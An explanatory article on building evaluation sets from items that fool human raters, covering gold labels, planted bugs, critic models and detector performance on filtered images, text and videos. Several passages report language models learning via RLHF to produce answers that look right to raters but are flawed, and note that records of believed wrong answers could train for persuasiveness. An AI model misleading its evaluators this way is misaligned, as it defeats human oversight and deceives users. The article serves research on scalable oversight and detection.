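# Selecting test items by how well they fool human raters

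## What does it mean to select test items by how well they fool people?

Selecting test items by human error is a way to build test sets for automatic systems that detect deception, mistakes or machine-made content. The builder collects many outputs, such as answers from a language model or pictures from an image generator, shows them to people, and keeps the ones they misjudge. The automatic system is then tested on those. The method is appealing because a wrong answer that everybody spots does little harm, so a system that also spots it adds little.

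An item is one thing to judge, such as an answer, a program, a summary or an image. Its gold label is the verdict that counts as correct in the test, and a rater is a person who judges the item without seeing that label. The generator is the model that produced the outputs. A detector is an automatic system that flags outputs that are deceptive, wrong or machine-made. It may be a critic model, which writes out the faults it finds in an answer, or a probe, a small classifier whose input is the numbers another model computes while producing an output.

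Programming shows clearly how a rater's judgment can differ from the gold label. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) counted a program as correct if it passed every test that came with the problem, 34 on average. Their raters had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. A program that fails on one unusual input can easily look right after ten minutes of checking.

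The misjudgement rate is the probability that a rater from a given group, under given conditions, judges an item wrongly. The definition includes the group and the conditions because the rate varies with them. For *BabelFake* (2026), a collection of fake videos in several languages, fluent speakers rated clips on a four-point scale from real to fake. The "deception rate", the share of fakes they rated real or probably real, ranged from about 11% for the least convincing method to 50% for the best two. For one tool, KeySync, it rose from 38% to 63% when the clip kept its authentic audio. The misjudgement rate also varies between items, which makes it possible to filter them by it. In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people sorted a set of 120 difficult pictures and were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance, but some pictures fooled people consistently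 more than others.

Builders also have to decide how to score unsure raters, and their rules differ. Wen and colleagues counted a rater as accepting an output only if the rater's confidence in it exceeded 50%. In a fact-checking study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, scored "can't confidently assess" as a mistake regardless of the gold label. A rater who is unsure about a wrong answer is therefore scored as correct under the first rule and as mistaken under the second.

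The source pool is all the items available before selection. A human-error filter is a rule that keeps only the items raters misjudge most. The filtered set is the items it keeps.

### Two ways to be wrong

A rater can accept a bad output or reject a good one, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. In *SynCred-Bench* (2026), a test of AI-made visual misinformation, one participant caught 88% of the fakes but also flagged 44% of the genuine items. Another caught 48% of the fakes and flagged 12% of the genuine items. Their overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 72% and 68%.

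Statistical terms such as "false positive" are confusing here because papers use them for opposite errors. Wen and colleagues use "false positive" for a wrong output that a rater accepts, while *SynCred-Bench* uses it for a genuine item that someone flags as fake. It is clearer to say that a rater accepted a bad output or rejected a good one.

Most human-error filters count only the acceptance of bad outputs. Yan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Sanity Check for AI-generated Image Detection*, kept an AI-made image in their test set Chameleon only if both of its annotators took it for a real photograph, and set no such condition for the real photographs. This makes sense if the concern is deception that goes unnoticed, but it ignores the rejection of good outputs, an error detectors are prone to. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI reviewers for chip designs, five of the reviewers caught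 between 110 and 114 of 114 faulty designs and would have looked almost perfect on a test of faulty designs alone, but AI reviewers routinely rejected correct designs.

### A small example

Suppose a generator answers 1,000 questions, and according to the gold labels, 700 answers are correct and 300 are wrong. Three raters judge each answer, and the rule keeps every wrong answer that at least two of them accept. The counts below are invented, but the pattern is ordinary.

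| Raters who accepted the wrong answer | Number of wrong answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | discard |
| One | 90 | discard |
| Two | 60 | keep |
| Three | 30 | keep |

The filtered set holds 90 answers, 9% of the pool. Raters made 900 judgements on all 300 wrong answers and accepted the answer in 300 of those judgements, a misjudgement rate of 33%. Within the filtered set, the rate was 78% (210 of 270 judgements).

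The rule discards 910 answers, made up of 210 wrong answers that most raters caught and all 700 correct answers. Suppose two or more raters rejected 80 of the correct answers. Those 80 misled people as thoroughly as the 90 wrong answers the rule keeps, but the rule still discards them.

The builder has to add correct answers back to the filtered set to measure false alarms. Without them, a detector that flagged everything would score 90 out of 90. If the builder draws 90 at random from the 700 correct answers, only about ten will be answers that most raters rejected. Most of the correct answers in the finished test will then look right, as the wrong ones do, so the test will be difficult only on its wrong answers. Half of the test's answers are also wrong, compared with 30% in the pool, so the share of a detector's alarms that are justified on the test is a poor guide to the share in use.

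### Why builders filter

One reason is that random samples have become too easy. Yan and colleagues say that earlier test sets for image detection took whatever the generators produced, and much of it had obvious flaws. AI tests in general have also become too easy. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems score so close together that measurement error hides the differences. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) measures saturation with an index, which is 0.92 for the mathematics test Math-500 and 0.55 for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that 29 of the sixty benchmarks in that study had high or very high saturation. For *MMGist* (2026), researchers ran twelve models that handle both images and text on 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks, and average accuracy was above 90% on 49.7% of the items.

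*SynthForensics* (Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve deepfake detectors that had all scored above 98 on FaceForensics++, an older collection of doctored face videos. The score is the chance, in percent, that a detector ranks a random fake above a random genuine video, so 50 is guessing. On new videos that had passed human inspection, the detectors' scores fell by an average of 27 points. The human inspection cannot account for most of this drop, because the new videos show wholly synthetic people and the old ones show altered recordings, which pose a different problem for a detector.

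A test that is too easy needs harder items, but not necessarily ones that people find hard. The reason to choose items that fool people is that a detector used alongside human reviewers should catch the errors they miss. Of the 300 wrong answers discussed earlier, most raters caught 210 and accepted 90. Suppose detector A catches 200 of the 210 and 30 of the 90, while detector B catches 140 of the 210 and 70 of the 90. A catches more of the whole pool, 230 against 210. But if an error counts as caught when either the majority of raters or the detector catches it, the total is 240 with A and 280 with B. Leaving false alarms aside, B is more useful to anyone who already has human reviewers, and only the score on the filtered set (33% for A, 78% for B) ranks it higher.

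An early measurement in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* points the same way. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) ran a critic model on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the criticism in hand, and marked it down substantially in 24% of those cases. Without a critic, a second rater marked down 6% of the "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat favors the critic, since the 24% covers only answers it had flagged.

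Later studies tested people and AI on the same items. Jain and colleagues used 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Single raters judged 75.1% of them correctly, a majority vote of raters 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Using people's judgments for just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared people and AI on 3,957 safety-related items. Groups of three raters were right on 62.5% and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. Always choosing the correct answer when the two disagreed would have reached 78.0%. That is 15.5 points more than people alone, the most that choosing between the two could add, and the whole gain comes from items that people misjudged. No method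 can choose that well, and the practical ones that Shi and colleagues tried added almost nothing on average.

Leotta and colleagues base their version of the argument on how an attacker behaves. Someone who fakes a video to commit fraud will throw away the takes that look fake, so the fakes in circulation are the ones that looked real to a person. The researchers therefore left out any generator whose videos their inspectors rejected more than a quarter of the time. This reasoning holds for a forger who checks the work, but less well for a language model's mistakes, which nobody screens before they reach a reader.

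Test builders can also select items by a model's mistakes, which makes the model the adversary because its errors decide which items stay. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses a hard subset of the 245 items, out of 2,092, that at least one of seven AI judges got wrong, and notes that this tilts the subset toward items that are hard for those seven. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) chose not to select hard images by detector error because that would build the blind spots of current detectors into the test.

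### Raters, training and oversight

Raters' mistakes matter beyond testing because developers also use human judgements to train generators. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a sample of a model's outputs. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because asking people to rate every output would cost too much. They then adjust the generator so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. The reward model learns to reproduce raters' mistakes as well as their sound judgements, so if raters tend to believe confident wrong answers, it gives those answers high scores.

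Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warned early, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, that a model might learn to give answers that look good to the evaluator but are systematically flawed. The field of scalable oversight tries to prevent this with methods, such as critic models, that help people judge AI outputs they could not judge reliably alone. Jain and colleagues prefer the name "amplified oversight", since "scalable" can also mean covering a large number of outputs. A test of these methods needs errors that unaided people miss, and a human-error filter is meant to supply them.

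Pictures selected because they fool people might still be easy for detectors. People and machines rely on different cues, so a picture that fools every viewer may carry a statistical trace that a detector finds immediately.

The filter may also keep some items by chance. An item with misjudgement rate p passes the two-out-of-three rule with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, so a wrong answer that four in five raters would catch (p = 0.2) still gets in about 10% of the time. Other items may have the wrong gold label, in which case the raters were right. Manual checking found that 27.8% of the 695 *MMGist* items that no model answered correctly were defective. Those items were selected by model failure, but selecting by human failure could collect bad labels in the same way.

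Raters with ten minutes may catch a fabricated fact but miss a subtle fallacy, and different raters would miss other things. The 90 answers in the example could therefore lean heavily toward one type of error or deception, and a detector's score would reflect that imbalance.

A record of which wrong answers people believed and which they saw through is also close to what a developer needs to train a reward model for persuasiveness. Researchers dispute how readily ordinary RLHF already pushes models toward persuasiveness. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* attributes much of what Wen and colleagues observed to faults in their training set-up, but accepts that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Someone who deliberately trained on a filtered set would be training for persuasiveness directly, rather than relying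 on that incentive.

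## How is such a test set built, and how is the right answer known?

A builder gathers a source pool, fixes a gold label for every item, collects blind ratings, sets a threshold for keeping an item, and then checks the items that pass. Labels should come before ratings, because a builder who has already seen the ratings will look hardest at the surprising items, and the labels will then depend partly on the judgements they are used to test.

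The pool has to be large because few answers qualify. In the earlier example, 1,000 answers yielded 90 wrong ones that at least two of three raters accepted. At that rate, a set of 200 needs about 2,200 answers, of which some 670 would be wrong. Raters need to see as many correct answers as wrong ones, despite the added expense, because raters who see only wrong answers soon learn to reject everything. With three raters judging each answer, this takes about 4,000 judgements.

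Blind rating means that raters see neither the gold label nor each other's verdicts, and don't know how the item was made. They also shouldn't have seen the text before. Saunders and colleagues gave a task to someone else if the first person had. The builder also has to record the time limit and the tools raters could use, since the misjudgement rate holds only under those conditions.

A stricter threshold gives fewer but more reliable items. If all three raters had to accept a wrong answer, the example would yield 30 items instead of 90, and each would cost three times as much. The final check covers both the label and the ratings. New raters can show whether an item still fools people or passed the threshold by luck.

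### Why the raters cannot supply the label

The right answers for such a test set cannot come from a majority vote of the raters, as they do in many labelling projects. If most raters accept a wrong answer, a majority vote labels it correct, and the filter finds no error to keep. The filter selects items on which the raters disagree with the source of the labels. These disagreements are human errors only where the source is more accurate than the raters. Where it is less accurate, the filter collects wrong gold labels.

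A machine can determine the right answer for some items. A test suite can show that a program fails, and a proof checker can confirm each step of a proof written in a formal language. But someone still has to make sure that the machine is checking the right thing. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated theorems from 50 papers into a formal language and reviewed the translations. AI audits then found translation mistakes in 11 of them. A proof checker would have accepted a valid proof of a mistranslated statement.

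Most summaries, factual answers and pictures can't be checked this way. Their labels have to come from a source with some other advantage over the raters. The four main options are knowing where the item came from, planting the error, using slower or more expert judges, and giving a second reviewer help from an AI.

### Known origin

If the test asks whether a person or a machine made an item, the builder can find the right answer from the item's origin with little effort. Yan and colleagues could label the pictures in Chameleon by where they came from, however real they looked. Genuine items are harder to verify. A photograph copied from the web may be synthetic or retouched, so a careful builder needs pictures with a traceable history, which cost more.

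Knowing that a model wrote an item, such as a summary, doesn't show whether the item is accurate. A test builder can be more certain of the right answer by starting from a question with a known answer and making it harder without changing that answer. *HARDEN* (Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) automated this for financial, medical and legal questions. One AI model rewrote each question, and an AI check threw out rewrites that no longer supported the original answer.

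The weak point is the claim that the correct answer stays the same after rewriting. Kumaran and colleagues asked people to judge 40 rewrites, half of which the AI check had rejected. Majorities accepted 39 of the 40, including 19 of the 20 rejected ones. The check may have been too strict, but it was right 85.7% of the time on a separate set of 21 pairs whose labels the researchers had agreed on themselves. Either way, the participants' votes gave almost no information about which labels were still correct.

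### Errors inserted on purpose

A builder can also take a correct answer, introduce an error, and record what it is. The error is then known even if every reviewer misses it, whereas reviewing answers afterward can't guarantee that their errors will be found.

Saunders and colleagues used this method in 2022 to test whether a model's criticisms help people find flaws. The task was to summarize one aspect of a story or article. For each question, one person wrote an honest summary, then a misleading one with a flaw that was hard to spot, and an "intended critique" describing the flaw. Other people then looked for as many flaws as they could, with no time limit. Some worked without help, and others saw eight criticisms written by a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

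People working alone found the intended flaw 27% of the time, and people with the model's criticisms found it 45% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of about five points. The criticisms made a real difference, but people who had them still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

The planted flaws also help guard against counting bad criticisms as real faults, since people who see more criticisms might simply accept more bad ones. Saunders and colleagues asked the writer of each misleading summary to judge the criticisms. The writers considered 71% of the criticisms made with help valid, compared with 73% of those made without, while the number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 without help to 0.96 with it. The writers knew the text well but were not neutral judges, because they had planted the flaws themselves. Some of the valid criticisms were new (0.24 per summary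 with help, 0.18 without), so a summary with one planted flaw may have others that nobody recorded.

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to computer code. They hired contractors from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT's training. The contractors inserted subtle bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also had to confirm that a critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler, both for themselves and for the critic.

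This rule tests the bugs against a model rather than people, but people also found them hard to catch. Other contractors, who typically had five years of Python experience and about fifty minutes per answer, reviewed the altered code and could run it. They caught substantially fewer of the inserted bugs than ChatGPT or CriticGPT, the critic that McAleese and colleagues trained. The researchers attributed this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

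For comparison, the researchers collected bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself and that a rater had already caught, so this set contained only bugs that a person could find. The inserted bugs were harder for people to find and more severe on average, but they were not the mistakes a model naturally makes.

Raters preferred model-written reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, but preferred CriticGPT's reviews only 63% of the time on code with detected bugs. Part of the drop probably comes from CriticGPT's training, which used mostly inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. The drop may also be partly because people had already found all the detected bugs once. A human-error filter is supposed to find natural errors that people missed, and neither set of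 bugs consists of those.

Inserted bugs did help in training. Critics trained only on reviews of unaltered code did far worse on both inserted and detected bugs. The researchers think this is probably because raters agree more about which review is better when they have a description of a known bug, and a reward model learns more from consistent ratings. The evidence is fairly thin, since GPT-4 rather than people did the scoring for this comparison. It also concerns only training, and inserted bugs could be good training material but still make an unrepresentative test.

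Another experiment used errors closer to the natural ones that fool people. The researchers sampled many ChatGPT solutions to hard programming-contest problems and used test suites to separate those that passed from those that failed. Contractors saw one of each and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. With enough sampling, the researchers could find pairs that people struggled to tell apart. A single review from an early critic did not significantly help the contractors. This method needs no planted bugs or expert judges, but it works only where a reliable test suite exists, and finding convincing failures takes a lot of computing.

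Planted errors remain popular because they are quick to make and simple to score. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer found 71, and all the reviewers together found 93. In each of the seven that they all missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Only planting could have revealed these shared misses. However, it is unknown how the planted errors compare with those in real papers, and Litvak did not measure false alarms. *K2-Horizon* (2026) raises the same doubt about mathematics papers, where inserted errors can be too odd to arise in practice.

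Editing can also leave traces, so a detector might learn to recognize a change of style in the code without understanding the bug. McAleese and colleagues tested for this by training classifiers to tell edited code from unedited code. Small models did poorly and larger ones did better, so the editing left no obvious trace, but a strong detector might still notice it.

### Slower or more expert judges

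Natural errors need a judge who can recognize them. The simplest advantage to give the judge is more time, and the reading test QuALITY did this by comparing unhurried readers with hurried ones. Expertise is harder to provide. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) reports a trial in which four AI systems attempted ten research problems in mathematics. About 30 expert referees graded the 39 solutions, with two or three on each.

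Experts also disagree. In *IMProofBench* (2025), two graders gave an AI-written proof the same mark on a four-point scale in 56.2% of cases. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the proof contained a logical error. The secondary graders knew less about the problems than the main graders, which probably lowered these figures. Even so, labels for the final result look much more reliable than labels for the kind of error.

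Fact-checking has a similar problem. For *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), specialists with fact-checking experience judged claims from AI answers about the news. Their agreement was 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed mostly about how strictly to read a claim, such as whether "most states" was justified, rather than about the facts. Senior experts settled the disputed cases, so every claim has a label, but some labels reflect a decision about strictness more than a factual finding.

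Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, dropped disputed items from a test set built from the First Proof solutions. They first removed one system whose proofs were full of errors. Of the rest, they kept only solutions that every referee considered seriously flawed or every referee considered essentially flawless. This left 16 proofs with 24 errors and fairly secure labels. The rule has a serious drawback for a human-error filter, because it removes proofs that fool one referee and not another, which are just the kind of item the filter is meant to select.

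### A second review with AI help

An AI assistant can point a reviewer to a flaw that the first rater missed. The best-known evidence is a test by McAleese and colleagues on answers that had been rated "flawless", most of which were not code. Reviewers helped by an AI critic marked down 24% of the answers, while second raters working without it in a separate repeat marked down 6%.

The 24% is a share of the flagged answers only, so it doesn't show that the critic made reviewers four times as good at finding errors. McAleese and colleagues do not report what share of the "flawless" answers the critic flagged. If it flagged a quarter of them, 24% of that quarter is 6% of the total, the same share the second raters found unaided. The critic would then have saved work, because people had to read only a quarter of the answers, but it would not have uncovered more errors.

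The reviewers also had different tasks: those working with the critic said whether its criticism had revealed a problem that substantially lowered the rating, while the second raters in the repeat rated the answer afresh. Neither group's judgments were checked against an independent gold label, although the critic was known to invent problems. A fair comparison would randomly assign half of the flagged answers to reviewers who see the criticism and half to reviewers who don't, then settle disagreements with a source that neither group had used.

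Later work shows how AI help can introduce errors into labels. Jain and colleagues gave raters different versions of their fact-checking assistant for the sentences on which it was least confident. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict did better than unaided raters where the assistant was right, but worse where it was wrong. Showing only search results and quoted evidence avoided this loss. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the assistant's hidden verdict was right, and did not fall where it was wrong (61.5% without help, 64.0% with it).

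Once the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy. Showing them everything, including the verdict and the assistant's confidence, lowered it.

Human judges who use an AI assistant may repeat its mistakes in their labels. If the detector under test is a similar model, it will tend to make the same mistakes, and the test will count them as correct. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) took precautions against this. It showed human judges an AI summary of possible issues in a proof but told the model not to give a verdict. It also compared how often the model's own verdicts matched the judges' before and after the summaries were introduced, since a rise would have suggested that the judges were following the model.

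AI is better at helping to show that something is wrong than that it is right. A person can confirm a specific error that a model points out, but a model that finds no error may have missed one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking tool called OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that had passed the company's internal review. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions survived. In another case, twelve rounds of checks by several leading models found no error in an early draft of a proof, so a builder might have labelled it correct, but OSVerify then found an error.

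### Recent collections of errors that reviewers missed

Since 2025, several groups have gathered errors that people missed in ordinary work. For most of these collections, they used no panel of blind raters and instead treated an error's presence in approved code or a published paper as evidence that people had missed it. The errors occurred naturally, but this method doesn't measure how often people misjudge them, and in some cases perhaps no reviewer looked at the faulty passage.

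In software, the right answer usually comes from a later repair. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, started from bug reports and their fixes and traced the repaired lines back to the change that had introduced the bug. AI models screened the candidates, and the researchers checked 40 bugs from the final set by hand and judged 37 valid. To compare these missed bugs with ones people had noticed, they gathered bugs that reviewers had caught before approving a change. The best AI reviewer found 79.6% of the caught bugs and 64.2% of the missed ones within its first five comments. The two groups came from different sources, so they may differ in more than whether a person noticed the bug.

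Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, took copies of 20 software projects as they stood at the start of 2025 and collected the bugs in them that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. To check these labels, an AI auditor and a human auditor reviewed a sample of 100. The AI rejected 17 bugs and the human 12, but they had only six rejections in common, so the researchers kept the whole set. The list is also far from complete, since AI reviewers reported many bugs that were not on it and a panel of AI models confirmed 84% of those as real. The panel's verdicts mostly matched a human grader's.

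When the test items are errors in research papers, the label often comes from an author admitting the mistake. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) drew on withdrawn papers and on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published work, and kept an error only if the paper's authors had acknowledged it. Barkallah and colleagues built another set in a similar way, from notes that mathematicians attach to revised papers. An author's admission is strong evidence that an error is real, but weaker evidence that reviewers missed it. *FLAWS* (2025) notes that not all withdrawn papers had been through peer review, and that withdrawal notes often don't name the exact error.

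The two groups also treated unlisted errors differently. Son and colleagues counted any error a model reported that wasn't on their list as a false alarm, because they thought the list was very unlikely to have missed any genuine errors. Barkallah and colleagues assumed that some of these extra reports were correct, so they treated their false-alarm counts as upper limits. The experience with software bugs supports the second approach.

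Some factual errors are easy to label because people missed them only by not checking. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports nearly 300 papers at language-technology conferences, most of them accepted, that cite works that do not exist or get citation details badly wrong. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 464 suspicious references in papers on computing education and, after cautious manual checks, confirmed 30 as invented. Reviewers could have caught such errors in a few minutes without special expertise.

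An AI can also find errors in work that people have already approved. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts examined 316 mistakes that an AI checker had reported in published AI papers, and confirmed 83.2% of them. Wilde and colleagues had a senior fact-checker review more than 200 claims that their experts had approved but an AI judge had flagged. In 60% of cases, the flag was either correct or pointed to a real ambiguity. One flagged claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained.

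| Collection | Errors | What they got past | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 500 software bugs | Review of a code change | A later bug report and fix |
| Paina and colleagues | 2,457 software bugs | Maintainers, up to January 2025 | A fix in the next 18 months |
| Son and colleagues | 91 errors in 83 papers | Authors and, for some papers, peer review | The authors' admission |
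| Barkallah and colleagues | 109 errors in 100 mathematics papers | Authors, before posting | The authors' revision notes |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | 30 invented references | Peer review | Manual checking |
| *To Err Is Human* | About 263 mistakes in AI papers | Peer review | An AI checker, then experts |

All of these collections leave out errors that nobody has found. These probably include the most deceptive ones, since an error that fools every later reader never leads to a bug fix or a correction. If the test's builder takes correct items from code and papers with no known fault, some of these undiscovered errors will also enter the test labelled as correct.

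## Are the items that fool people also hard for automatic detectors?

Items that fool people are hard for a detector only if it tends to fail on the same items. If its errors are unrelated to theirs, selecting items that fool people barely changes its score. If it fails mainly on items that people judge correctly, this selection makes the test easier for it.

In the earlier example, most raters accepted 90 of the 300 wrong answers, and those 90 became the filtered set. If a detector misses 60 of the 300, its miss rate on the whole pool is 20%. Its miss rate on the filtered set could be anywhere from 0%, if none of the 60 are in that set, to 67%, if all of them are.

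| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors | Opposed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters and detector both miss | 18 | 45 | 6 |
| Only the raters miss | 72 | 45 | 84 |
| Only the detector misses | 42 | 15 | 54 |
| Both catch | 168 | 195 | 156 |
| Detector's miss rate on the pool | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Detector's miss rate on the filtered set | 20% | 50% | 7% |
| Phi | 0 | 0.49 | −0.22 |

Phi (φ) is the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes, here whether the raters miss an answer and whether the detector misses it. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when both miss exactly the same answers. If a detector misses a share m of the pool, and a share h of the pool fools people, the detector's miss rate on the answers that fool people is m + φ√(m(1 − m)(1 − h)/h). With m = 0.2 and h = 0.3, the square root is about 0.61, so even a modest phi of 0.2 would raise the miss rate from 20%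 to 32%. Filtering has less effect when most of the pool fools people, because it then removes few answers.

### Images that passed for photographs

The best-known evidence that images that fool people are also hard for detectors is Chameleon, a test set that Yan and colleagues built. They gathered more than 150,000 AI-made images from three websites where users share their work, and removed small, duplicate and unsuitable ones. The test set contains the 11,170 remaining images that fooled both annotators, along with 14,863 genuine photographs.

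Most detectors did very badly on Chameleon. Yan and colleagues trained ten detectors on GenImage, a collection of images from eight generators. Eight of the detectors caught fewer than 10% of Chameleon's fakes, and AIDE, the researchers' own detector, caught 26.8%. UnivFD caught 85.5%, but it also labeled 58.4% of the real photographs as fake. A version of UnivFD trained only on images from ProGAN, an older generator, caught 3.2% of the fakes.

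Yan and colleagues concluded that images which challenge human perception are also extremely difficult for AI models. But they report no detector scores for the images that their annotators recognized as AI-made, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from selecting images that fooled people. The images came from sites where people adjust their pictures by hand, often with custom models, and most were much larger than the images in older test sets. Either their origin or their size could make them hard for a detector, whether or not they fool people.

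Detectors fail in the same way on unfiltered images. The detector CNNSpot, trained on ProGAN images, scored 100% on new ProGAN images and 51% on ordinary output from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Half the images in each test were real, so a detector can score 51% by calling nearly everything real.

PatchCraft's result is another reason for doubt. This detector compares how neighboring pixels relate in the detailed and plain parts of a picture, which annotators can't judge by eye. The filter should have left most of that evidence intact, yet PatchCraft caught only 1.4% of the fakes. Careful retouching might both fool people and disturb these pixel relationships, but the origin of the images seems the more likely cause.

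Newer detectors have not done much better. In *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors on Chameleon and found accuracies from 57.3% to 63.2%. A detector that called every picture real would score 57.1%.

The researchers then used 100 test images to adjust each detector's cutoff, the score above which it calls an image fake. On GenImage, this raised the average accuracy of a detector called RINE from 81.8% to 97.9%, so RINE had been separating real images from fake ones well but with the wrong cutoff. On Chameleon, the same adjustment raised RINE's accuracy only from 58.5% to 58.8%, and no detector got above 68.0%. Chameleon therefore remains hard even with a better cutoff, but this experiment doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from the filter and how much from the images' origin.

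In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), Liang, Ma and colleagues compared detectors' scores on videos that fooled people and on unfiltered videos, a comparison that Chameleon lacks. They generated videos of wars, disasters and other crises, and selected 633 that all five of their reviewers called real. Seven conventional detectors averaged 47.5 on these videos, two points below their average of 49.5 on unfiltered videos with matching sources. Guessing would score 50.

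This is weak evidence against overlap, because the detectors were already guessing on the unfiltered crisis videos, although they had scored between 67.6 and 98.6 on older public tests. A filter can noticeably lower a detector's score only if the detector works reasonably well on the source pool. The performance of Google's Gemini, a general model that accepts video, followed human difficulty more closely than that of the conventional detectors. On the filtered videos, Gemini averaged about 55% across real and generated clips.

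### Text and reviews that fooled people

*Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) is the classic evidence against overlap, and its title states its finding. The study used GPT-2, an early language model. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one, and the study compared three ways of picking. "Top-k" sampling chose only among the 40 most likely words. "Nucleus" sampling chose among the most likely words that together made up 96% of the probability. Unrestricted sampling could choose any word.

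University students who had first practiced on ten examples did worst on text from top-k sampling, judging it correctly 64% of the time. Of the three kinds of generated text, it was the easiest for detectors built on the language model BERT, provided they had trained on text of the same kind. People notice odd words and contradictions, which usually begin with an unlikely word choice. Top-k sampling avoids those choices, so its text reads smoothly, but it uses common words too often. A detector can measure that excess, which readers don't notice.

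That condition changes the meaning of the result. Ippolito and colleagues also tested each detector on text from the other sampling methods:

| Judge | Top-k text | Nucleus text | Unrestricted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 77% | 71% |
| Detector trained on top-k text | 90% | 57% | 44% |
| Detector trained on nucleus text | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Detector trained on unrestricted text | 48% | 64% | 82% |
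| Detector trained on a mixture | 89% | 74% | 72% |

The detector trained on unrestricted text did worst on top-k text, as people did, and scored below the 50% expected from guessing. A test builder who tried only that detector would have seen evidence that text that fools people is also hard for detectors. The human figures rest on only 50 machine-written excerpts per method, too few to draw firm conclusions from the gap between 71% and 77%. The percentages are out of date because current models write far better than GPT-2, but later work has repeatedly found that a detector's performance depends on its training data.

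An earlier study of fake hotel reviews found a much larger gap between people and machines. In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) paid online workers a dollar each to write 400 glowing reviews of Chicago hotels, as if the hotel's marketing department had asked for them. They added 400 five-star reviews from TripAdvisor that they took to be truthful. Three students judged 160 of these reviews and were right 62%, 57% and 53% of the time. Only the first did significantly better than chance.

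The best classifier was right on 89.8% of all 800 reviews. It used counts of single words, word pairs and psychological categories such as emotion words. Truthful reviewers wrote more about physical details such as the bathroom, the floor and the location, while the writers of fakes more often mentioned a husband, a vacation or themselves. The researchers tested the classifier only on hotels that weren't in its training data, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing details of particular hotels. But it may have learned some differences between paid writers and TripAdvisor users that are unrelated to lying.

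Ott and colleagues warn against comparing the students' results directly with the classifier's, since the students saw only a fifth of the reviews. But their figures limit how much the classifier's accuracy could have dropped if it were tested only on fakes that fooled people. Of the 80 fakes that the students judged, 61 fooled at least two of them. The classifier caught 89.8% of fakes overall, so it would miss about eight in a batch of 80. Even if all eight were among the 61, it would still catch 87% of those 61. The classifier made so few errors that they can't have overlapped much with the students' errors.

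### Comparisons across generators

A filter also tends to favor the output of some generators over others, so it matters whether the generators that fool people are also hard for detectors. *Organic or Diffused* (Ha, Passananti and colleagues, 2024) compared people and detectors on 280 human artworks and 350 AI-made ones from five generators. Non-artists identified 50% of the Midjourney images and 51% of the Adobe Firefly images as AI-made, against 67% for each of the two easiest generators. Hive, a commercial detector, also did worse on Midjourney and Firefly, identifying 94% and 91% of their images, against 100% for the two easiest.

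The images that fool people overlap with those that are hard for Hive, but Hive still caught nine in ten images from the generator it detected least well. Ha and colleagues suspect that Firefly was hard for Hive because it was new and there were few Firefly images to train on, which is a different reason from the ones that make an image convincing to a person.

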